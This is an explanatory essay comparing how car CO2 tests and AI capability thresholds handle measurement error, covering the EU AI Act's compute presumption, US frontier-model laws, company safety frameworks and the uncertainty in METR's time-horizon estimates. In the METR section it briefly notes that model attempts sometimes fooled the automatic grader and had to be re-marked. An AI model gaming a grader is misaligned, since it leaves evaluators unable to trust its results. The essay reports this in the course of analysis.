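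A car's CO2 emissions per kilometre depend on speed, acceleration, temperature, weight and battery charge, so the official figure is partly defined by the test. Neither the NEDC nor the WLTP test cycle gives the one "true" value. No single ratio converts NEDC figures to WLTP figures for all cars, because a hybrid and a heavy diesel may have the same NEDC figure but different WLTP figures.

EU Regulation 2017/1153 handled this with a correlation procedure. The manufacturer tested a car on the WLTP and declared its own NEDC figure. CO2MPAS, a simulation program from the Joint Research Centre, then used data from the WLTP test to calculate what the car would have emitted on the NEDC. If the simulated figure was no more than 4% above the declared one, the declared figure counted. If the difference was larger, the manufacturer could accept the simulated figure or have the car tested on the NEDC.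 The rules also provided for some physical tests at random.

New cars therefore had both figures for a time, and the results for 2020 served to translate each manufacturer's target. Leaving aside an adjustment for the weight of the cars, the formula was

WLTP target for 2021 = NEDC target × (average WLTP figure in 2020 / average NEDC figure in 2020).

A manufacturer that exactly met a target of 95 on the NEDC, and whose cars averaged 115 on the WLTP, would get a new target of 115. The change of test would not make its target harder or easier to meet.

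The weakness is that manufacturers could influence both averages. The 4% tolerance let them declare about 96 g/km for a car that scored 100 in the simulation. The lower figure made it easier to meet the 2020 target and, because it is in the denominator of the formula, also raised the target for 2021.

The WLTP figure was even easier to exploit, because manufacturers could declare a higher value than they had measured. Until 2020 no CO2 target depended on this figure. If the manufacturer in the example declared values 5% too high, its average and its new target would both be about 121 g/km instead of 115. It could then declare the correct values from 2021 and appear to have saved 6 g/km without changing any of its cars. The effect would have lasted, because the EU defined its targets for 2025 and 2030 as percentage reductions from the 2021 level. Taxes and advertising discouraged this, because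 buyers prefer a car with a low official figure, but they did not always prevent it.

In 2018 the Commission reported that declared WLTP values were on average several per cent above the measured ones. It also found signs that manufacturers had prepared some cars to emit more in the WLTP test, for example by switching off the start-stop system or starting with a drained battery. The legislators then based the starting point for the 2025 and 2030 targets on measured values. This removed the gain from declaring too much, but manufacturers can still inflate the measured value by deliberately preparing a car to emit more.

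The results of one year determined how strict later targets would be, so companies had an incentive to make their vehicles look dirtier in that year's tests, the reverse of the usual incentive. A regulator who translates a threshold from one test to another should therefore use results that the regulated companies had no reason to distort, either because an independent laboratory produced them or because they date from before anyone knew what they would be used for.

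### A change of test for AI models

METR made a similar change in January 2026, when it revised the tests behind its "time horizon" estimates. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in about half of its attempts. METR expanded its test set from 170 to 228 tasks, more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, and switched to different testing software. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had covered before.

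The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes when the tasks changed, although the model was the same. The two estimates are compatible within their error ranges. But if a law had set a capability threshold at three hours and used only the central estimate, GPT-5 would have been below the threshold on the old tasks and above it on the new ones.

No single factor could convert the threshold from the old tasks to the new ones. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, which slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. The measured pace of progress also rose, as the horizon's doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

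METR did much of what the CO2 rules required. It published old and new results for the same models. It also ran five of them on the old tasks with both sets of software, which showed that the software explained only a small part of the change. But some of the other 19 models were no longer available. An old car can be retested, but once a developer withdraws a model, the only result left may be from a test that nobody uses any more.

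METR does not develop the models it tests, so it had no manufacturer's reason to distort the comparison. A developer would have such a reason if its own results were used to convert a legal threshold to a new set of tasks. The developer could test existing models with little effort on the old tasks and a great deal on the new ones, making the new tasks look easier than they are and obtaining a higher threshold for its next model.

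## AI thresholds in law and company policy, and the margins they contain

Few legal duties yet depend on a capability score such as a time horizon. Whether a law on advanced AI covers a model mostly depends on how much computation was used to train it, and developers decide which capabilities call for safeguards. Some of these rules allow for error. The clearest allowance is a 30% margin in EU guidelines, which works differently from the deduction applied to speed readings in Germany.

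### The EU's test and its presumption

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

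A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects this capability threshold to change as models improve, so two models with identical scores could fall on different sides of it if one came out two years later. The definition also requires comparing two uncertain results. If two models' success rates each have a standard uncertainty of 3 percentage points and the errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard uncertainty of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points.

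In practice, most cases start with a simpler measure, the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure, or of learning that it will.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, for example with benchmark results or forecasts of them. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission asks whether its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. Doubt about the test results therefore counts against the provider, as it does against a supplier who wants to prove that a part is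 good under the ISO convention. The guidelines don't specify how far below the frontier a model has to score.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 compute threshold if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The compute figure therefore works a bit like the first laboratory test for nandrolone, which picks out suspect samples for closer examination, except that an AI provider's duties start before that examination takes place.

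### What the 30% margin does

Nobody counts the operations in a training run one by one. The guidelines describe two ways to estimate them. One uses the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is the peak speed of a chip and U is the share of that speed it achieves on average. The other uses the design of the model. For many language models,

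C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data.

Suppose a developer plans to run 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each can do 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and the developer expects to achieve 35% of that. The estimated total is about 0.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. If the chips achieve 40% instead, the total is 1.04 × 10^25, just over it.

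Providers may use any estimation method, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. An estimate of 0.9 × 10^25 is therefore compatible with a true figure from 0.63 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^25.

| Estimate (× 10^25) | Range at 30% either way | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
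| 0.7 | 0.49–0.91 | monitor compute use |
| 0.9 | 0.63–1.17 | monitor compute use |
| 1.2 | 0.84–1.56 | notify the Commission |
| 1.5 | 1.05–1.95 | notify the Commission |

The guidelines mostly settle the case of 0.9. Before the main training run, the provider compares its compute estimate with the threshold. If the estimate is lower, the provider does not have to notify yet, but must closely monitor its actual and expected compute and notify if the total is going to exceed the threshold. This is simple acceptance, because the provider does not add the 30% margin to the estimate or subtract it. The margin is not a guard band but a limit on how uncertain the estimate may be, like the caps on test uncertainty for shop scales.

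Some doubt remains because, under the guidelines, notification may also be due early if the provider can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. If the true figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.63 and 1.17, the probability that it exceeds 1 is 0.17/0.54, or 31%. If the errors follow a normal curve and the 30% is twice the standard uncertainty, the probability is 23%. The guidelines do not specify whether either probability counts as "reasonably likely", or what level of confidence the 30% represents.

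The margin does not clearly protect a provider whose estimate turns out to be wrong, either. The Act's threshold applies to the computation actually used, so if the true total was 1.1 × 10^25, the presumption applied even though an estimate of 0.9 × 10^25 was within the permitted error. A provider who made an honest estimate and kept good records would probably have a good argument against a fine, but not the certainty that a German driver gets from a fixed deduction. With any estimate between 0.77 and 1.43 × 10^25, the model could be above or below the threshold.

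A 30% margin seems realistic for a developer, which knows the inputs to the calculation, but a regulator working from public information may be unable to check that the developer's estimate falls within it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared a simple and a detailed calculation of the compute used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The results were 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, estimates from hardware and from model design can differ by up to a factor of two.

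The study recommends that providers report both estimates and use their harmonic mean. This can decide a close case when the threshold is 10^25. If the estimates are 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25, their ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but their harmonic mean is 2 × 0.8 × 1.3 / (0.8 + 1.3) × 10^25, or about 0.99 × 10^25, which is below it. The harmonic mean is never above the ordinary average, so it slightly favours the provider.

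### What counts as training compute

Disagreement about the measurand can matter far more than errors of 30%. Developers often train a model partly on synthetic data, which another model has generated. Unless this data is publicly accessible, the guidelines count the computation used to generate it, including any data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues would exclude this computation, partly because the same data can train many models. They acknowledge, however, that the Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the things to include.

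The gap is even larger when a developer combines existing models. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, that together form a new one. They would count only the largest component, which gives 10^25, while the guidelines count the computation that went into all the combined weights, which gives 10^26. The figures differ because the definitions differ, so better record-keeping would not reconcile them. The guidelines do at least set a definition, as legislators did when they defined drink-driving by breath alcohol, and this gives the 30% a clear meaning.

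### The debate on raising the threshold

Inferring a model's capability from its training compute is less reliable than estimating the compute itself. Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that better training methods achieve the same capability with less compute. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the large model does not count towards the small one's total. Reasoning models add to the problem because they do much of their computation after training, when they answer questions.

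These arguments suggest that 10^25 is too high to catch every dangerous model. Most of the political pressure, however, has been to cover fewer models, because the number above the threshold is growing quickly. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed 10^25, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a fast way to contest the presumption.

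France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26, with a review twice a year. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year but put work on systemic-risk criteria further back, according to an internal note reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). By April it had still not committed to a change, though Bertuzzi, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

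Measurement error would not justify a tenfold increase in the threshold. To be sure that no model below 10^25 had to notify, the Commission would need to raise the acceptance limit only to about 1.43 × 10^25. The rest of the increase would be a decision about which models deserve attention and how many the regulator can examine, much as the extra 0.6 in the first conformity factor mostly reflected what carmakers could manage. That may be a good reason to raise the threshold, and the Act lets the Commission do so by itself through a delegated act. The cities' case about car emissions involved a dispute over this kind of power.

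Erben and colleagues also discuss a threshold that would follow the frontier automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. It would need fewer political decisions, but leading companies could influence it through what they disclose. European regulators had the same problem when carmakers' own test results determined their later CO2 targets.

### Safety margins in the Code of Practice

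The Act's compute figure determines who has duties, and the Code of Practice then adds capability thresholds. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code must write a framework that defines "systemic risk tiers" and describes the safeguards they would need at each tier. They must also estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They may give these estimates as ranges or probability distributions, and they must state their assumptions and uncertainties.

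Measure 4.1 of the Code requires companies to incorporate a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and take account of uncertainty, including possible capability gains after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that might fail. This covers more kinds of error than any of the devices for cars or drivers, although it is doubtful whether a margin can account at all for tests that understate a model's ability.

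However, the Code gives no figure for the margin and no method for calculating one. The company chooses the tiers, runs most of the tests and sets the margin. German laboratories, by contrast, cannot choose their own safety addition for blood alcohol. The Commission can challenge a company's margin, but without a figure or a formula it would find it hard to show that the margin is too small.

### United States: compute and money

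California, New York and Illinois have statutes on frontier models that now use practically the same definition. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally also set a minimum training cost of $100 million and covered distilled models. According to Maldonado, amendments in March 2026 replaced this with California's wording, and Illinois SB 315 matches it. The draft federal Great American AI Act does too.

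The triggers are therefore compute and money, not measured capability. The definition also has no equivalent of the EU's 30% allowance for errors in estimating compute, so it does not specify how accurate a developer's estimate of 0.9 × 10^26 has to be. Revenue is much easier to establish, because companies already have audited accounts. But it is a poor indicator of what a model can do, and two developers with equally capable models may have quite different duties because one sells more.

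Unlike the EU's law, California's does not let developers rebut the definition by showing that a model is weak. This makes the law more predictable, but it also means that the law covers some harmless models. Maldonado would like Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would be closer to the purpose of these laws, but it would replace a quantity that developers can estimate to within 30% with one that depends on the choice of tasks and the tester's effort.

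### What company frameworks say

Most details of capability thresholds are in developers' own frameworks, which the EU and California increasingly require. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI word their cyberattack thresholds.

A model reaches the cyber threshold in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework if it helps enough with serious attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" if, for example, it can carry out complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, from February 2026, has no cyber threshold. The previous version listed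 the danger but left the exact threshold open, and version 3.0 dropped the category, although the company still tests for it.

OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's level describes the harm that would follow. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" before it reached Google DeepMind's level, even if both companies tested it perfectly. None of these descriptions contains a number from which a tester could subtract a margin. A tester can calculate the uncertainty of a 47% success rate, but must separately judge what success rate amounts to "severe scale".

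The frameworks contain another kind of buffer. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests with an "alert threshold", which is meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. This mainly protects against capability growth between tests. If the tests underestimate a model's capabilities, the alert will also come late. The framework does not specify the size of the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level.

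Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used a number to determine when to test, not to allow for measurement error. The company would fully assess a model once it had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, meaning compute adjusted for better training methods, or once six months of later improvements had accumulated. This is more like the yearly verification of a speed camera than the 3 km/h deduction. OpenAI's framework has no numerical buffer for measurement error either.

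### A proposal for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues want to replace this variety with common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them, while companies remain free to be stricter. For misuse, they would base the threshold on expected harm per year. For each type of attack, this is

E = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that one succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. Subtracting the same product without AI gives the harm that AI adds.

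The result also depends on how a company releases the model. The proposal multiplies the harm by a factor that is 1 for public access through the company's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the model. Suppose the limit were $1 billion a year and a model available through public access added $0.7 billion of harm. If the factor for downloading were 2, releasing the same model for download would add $1.4 billion and exceed the limit. A threshold based only on capability would treat both releases the same.

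The drawback is that the calculation is long and its errors compound. If N, P and h each have an independent uncertainty of 30%, their product has an uncertainty of roughly √(30² + 30² + 30²), or 52%. P is itself the product of the chances of getting through each phase of an attack. With five phases and an 80% chance at each, an attack succeeds 33% of the time. If the true chance at each phase is 70%, it succeeds only 17% of the time, so overestimating the chance at every phase by 10 percentage points nearly doubles the estimated harm.

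The data are also limited. The proposal starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It treats the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. Evidence on what models can do comes partly from a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. The proposal describes its parameter values as illustrative and says that the calculation does not determine whether a company may release a model. It proposes no number for biological weapons, citing too little evidence.

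They take a different approach to AI that automates AI research. Testers would measure the pace of AI progress, establish a normal trend and check whether a new model breaks it. All three companies' existing language on this risk fits such a threshold, so agreement may be easier here than on cyberattacks. But the result would depend on the index used to measure progress and on which period counts as normal. Changing its tasks shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time for recent models, and testers would have to distinguish such a revision from a real acceleration.

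## How uncertain AI capability scores are

A tester applying any of these thresholds needs to know how far off the test result could be. The best-documented case is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR publishes its data and an uncertainty interval for each estimate, and outsiders have re-analysed the results. The intervals are far wider than the permitted error of a speed camera, and they leave out some potentially large errors.

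### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's 228 tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from a second to about 30 hours. To time a task, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For times of 2 and 8 hours, this is √(2 × 8), or 4 hours, whereas the ordinary mean is 5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

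METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes what happens next. The model attempts each task six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Staff look for attempts that fooled the program and correct the marks. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

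Here t is the human time for a task and p(t) is the model's predicted success rate. If t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

METR picks the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable. Many tasks are similar, so METR groups them into 79 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

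For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. Those figures imply a slope of about 0.6 and the following success rates.

| Human time for the task | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 12 hours | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 95% | 81% | 66% | 50% | 37% |

The curve is so flat that a small error in the success rate becomes a large error in the horizon. If the model's true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, its horizon would be 24 hours, assuming the same slope. Even an error of 3 percentage points, the standard uncertainty in the Heron example, would shift the horizon by about 22%.

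### Luck in the choice of tasks

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data to estimate how much a result would vary. It draws task families at random, so that some come up more than once and others not at all, then does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task. It fits a new curve to each sample. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval, which shows roughly how different the estimate might have been if METR had written other tasks of the same kind.

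In December 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's inventors, wrote in a METR note that readers should take those error bars literally and the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Earlier intervals usually extended by a factor of about 2 in each direction.

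METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, two months later, was about 14.5 hours. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to 8 or 20 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculation, an extra term that had made all the curves slightly too flat. This lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. The interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

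The intervals grew because the suite had few tasks left that the models could not do. It had 19 software engineering tasks that take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. To show that a model's horizon is below 40 hours, a tester would need to see it fail most of the time on 40-hour tasks, but METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours. The upper end of 66 hours is therefore an extrapolation to tasks more than twice as long as any in the suite.

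A German speed camera is allowed an error of 3%, so a reading of 120 km/h means a true speed between about 116 and 124 km/h. If the camera were as uncertain as METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, the true speed could be anywhere from 53 to 660 km/h. With the factor of 2 that was usual for earlier models, it could be anywhere from 60 to 240 km/h. This comparison understates the difference, because a camera must stay within 3% every time, whereas a 95% interval should miss the true value about once in 20 cases.

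Running the model more times on the same tasks would hardly narrow the interval. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes people. A seventh or eighth attempt mostly repeats the results of the first six, so adding tasks, especially long ones, would help more.

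But timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and timing four costs at least $32,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on such work, since it could last weeks and many of them have jobs.

METR has nevertheless extended its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented updated results on 20 November. The added tasks include more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person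 about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can do is doubling about every 3.6 months. The earlier suite could not have directly tested whether models can complete week-long tasks, because all its tasks were shorter.

### Choices in the analysis

The bootstrap resamples the tasks but fits the same type of curve every time. If that type is wrong, every fit has the same error, and the interval does not include it.

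METR examined these choices in a March 2026 note and found that better results can lower a model's measured horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all of these failures to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there make the whole fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a much longer task length.

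The curve can also underestimate a model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay from December 2025, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of attempts on tasks of one to two hours, yet had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model solved no tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the curve down. The 60% figure was uncertain by 15 percentage points either way, so the discrepancy is not conclusive, but it shows how much results at one task length can affect the estimate at another.

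METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A version with the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families that METR had left out of the fit.

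Nguyen and Fithian started from that version and dropped another assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from data on 26 models. Difficulty was almost constant for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily outside that range. Some of their estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the new and old curves nearly coincide.

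Their result still matters for today's models because it concerns the scale itself. A kilometre per hour is the same at 30 as at 130, but a tenfold increase in horizon can take different amounts of improvement. Going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nobody knows whether there is another range, among tasks that take weeks, where the horizon grows quickly with little improvement. If there is, a model could go from a horizon of one week to one of three with hardly any gain in ability, and a legal threshold in that range would depend heavily on details of the fit.

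METR also had to decide whether to use the roughly 15% of its tasks that it had already made public, since a developer might have trained a model on them. Leaving them out changed most 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from five research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate. If so, the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a model's estimated horizon.

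### Errors in the human times

The time horizon measures AI capability in human working time, which is known only roughly for each task. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Averaging four attempts would reduce the factor of 3 to about 1.6. But the longest tasks, which matter most for the best models, more often have only an expert estimate.

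Random errors of this kind make the best models look better than they are. Tasks rank among the longest partly because someone overestimated them, so METR expects most of the longest tasks to be shorter than their labels. To estimate the size of the effect, METR added more noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced the horizon for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. For the best models in general, METR suggests a reduction of about 30%, but can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

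Experts' time estimates can also be biased in one direction. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI models on financial work, compared an expert's advance estimates with the times analysts actually needed. The estimates averaged 12.5 hours per task, about 31% below the actual average of more than 18. This result may not apply to METR's programming tasks, because the work is different and the analysts were slowed down by having to follow detailed marking criteria. But if METR's experts were similarly optimistic, long tasks would take longer than their labels indicate and the true horizons would be higher, whereas METR's correction goes in the opposite direction.

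*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), another re-analysis of METR's data, shows that the type of error also matters. Measured times that scatter around the true ones bias inferences from the shape of the curve. This bias does not arise when the true times scatter around an assigned value, for example because an expert gave ten different tasks the same round number. METR's data probably contain both types of error, so a single correction is hard to justify.

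In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Random error widened the intervals by only 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

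A systematic error had a much larger effect. Suppose the people METR hired were all faster or slower than the professionals they are meant to represent, by about as much as one person typically differs from another. According to ErnestScribbler, this would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. In the formula, success depends only on t / h, so if every t is 2.3 times too long, the fitted h is also 2.3 times too long.

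Nobody has shown that METR's times are off by that much, but it is also unclear what the correct times would be. METR says that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it hired, and that someone who already knew the project would need less time than a newcomer. A task that takes a new contractor two hours might take a regular employee 40 minutes. Part of this factor is therefore an open question about the measurand, which more timing cannot settle until someone specifies whose working time counts.

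The trend is much more reliable than the individual estimates. If all human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon rises by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. It could change more if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR assigned stronger programmers to harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable than either estimate alone, since both models faced the same tasks. A threshold at a fixed number of hours does not gain this reliability, because it depends on the level of a single estimate.

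### An uncertainty budget

Metrologists list each source of error in a measurement and its size in an "uncertainty budget", then combine the sizes. The Joint Research Centre did this for portable exhaust instruments. The table is an uncertainty budget for the 50% horizon of a recent model, using figures from METR and ErnestScribbler.

| Source of error | Effect on the horizon | In METR's interval? |
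|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | often a factor of 2 either way | yes |
| Luck in individual attempts | small | yes |
| Type of curve | down by up to 35% | no |
| Including public tasks | usually 5–10%; down 40% for Opus 4.6 without them | partly, as an effect of task choice |
| Random error in human times | down by about 30%, possibly 0–60% | no |
| Ignoring failed human attempts | up by 28–47% if counted | no |
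| Systematic error in human times | a factor of 2.3 either way | no |

These errors multiply the horizon instead of adding to it, so it is easiest to combine their logarithms. A 95% interval of a factor of 2 corresponds to a standard uncertainty of ln 2 / 1.96, or 0.354. For the type of curve and the random error in human times, there is only a range. Dividing half the width of each range by √3, as OIML does with permitted errors, gives 0.124 and 0.265. If the three errors are independent, the total is

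√(0.354² + 0.124² + 0.265²) ≈ 0.46,

and the 95% interval grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.46), or about 2.5. That is a modest increase, and it supports METR's view that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis.

If the systematic error is at most a factor of 2.3, the same rule gives an uncertainty of ln 2.3 / √3, or 0.481. Including it raises the total to 0.66 and widens the interval to a factor of about 3.7 either way. An estimate of 3 hours would then be compatible with anything from about 50 minutes to 11 hours, compared with 1.5 to 6 hours when only the choice of tasks is included.

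This calculation is crude. The 2.3 is an assumed error, and someone who trusts METR's choice of professionals could reasonably use a smaller one. The corrections for curve type and noise also overlap, because METR found that different curves gave more similar results after it corrected for noise. Most of the errors METR studied push in the same direction, so a full correction would lower the estimate as well as widen the interval. For Opus 4.6, correcting for noise and leaving out the public tasks gives between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, depending on the curve. Some of those values are just below the interval's lower end of 5.3 hours, although each choice alone keeps the estimate inside the interval.

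The budget also has no row for elicitation, which could make the true ability higher than any of these figures suggest.

### What people take the score to mean

All of this concerns how accurately METR estimates success on its own kind of task. People who quote a time horizon usually mean something broader, such as how much of a programmer's work, or anyone's, a model could take over. Even a perfectly precise time horizon might not measure that. Statisticians call the question of whether a score measures what it is meant to measure "construct validity".

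Using the same method, METR found horizons for mathematics similar to those for software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that depends on reading the screen. In one type of freelance programming test, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model could do it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical puzzles, treats its horizons as summaries of one benchmark because they depend on that benchmark's human times and mix of problems. A 40-fold difference between fields is far larger than any item in the uncertainty budget, and more data would not reduce it.

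Software tasks in the suite also differ from ordinary software work in that they are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have a result that a program can check. Developers train models on problems with these features, so a model may be better at these tasks than at the work they are meant to represent. METR found that models did worse on its "messier" tasks and that their success dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

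In its November update, METR tested this more directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR chose tasks that require judgement because they are relevant to automating AI research. A threshold for that ability based only on the software tasks could therefore make a model seem closer to automating AI research than it is.

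Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons on METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI in their own research work. At 80% success, the horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR figures from another index of AI ability, so part of the difference may come from the conversion. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. But these problems would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33.

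## Applying decision rules to AI capability scores

A legislature could still attach a duty to a time horizon if it chose a decision rule for the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.6, a demanding test case, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval that Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. Suppose one law places duties on models with a time horizon above 8 hours, and another on models with a time horizon above 40 hours.

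### Three rules for a 12-hour estimate

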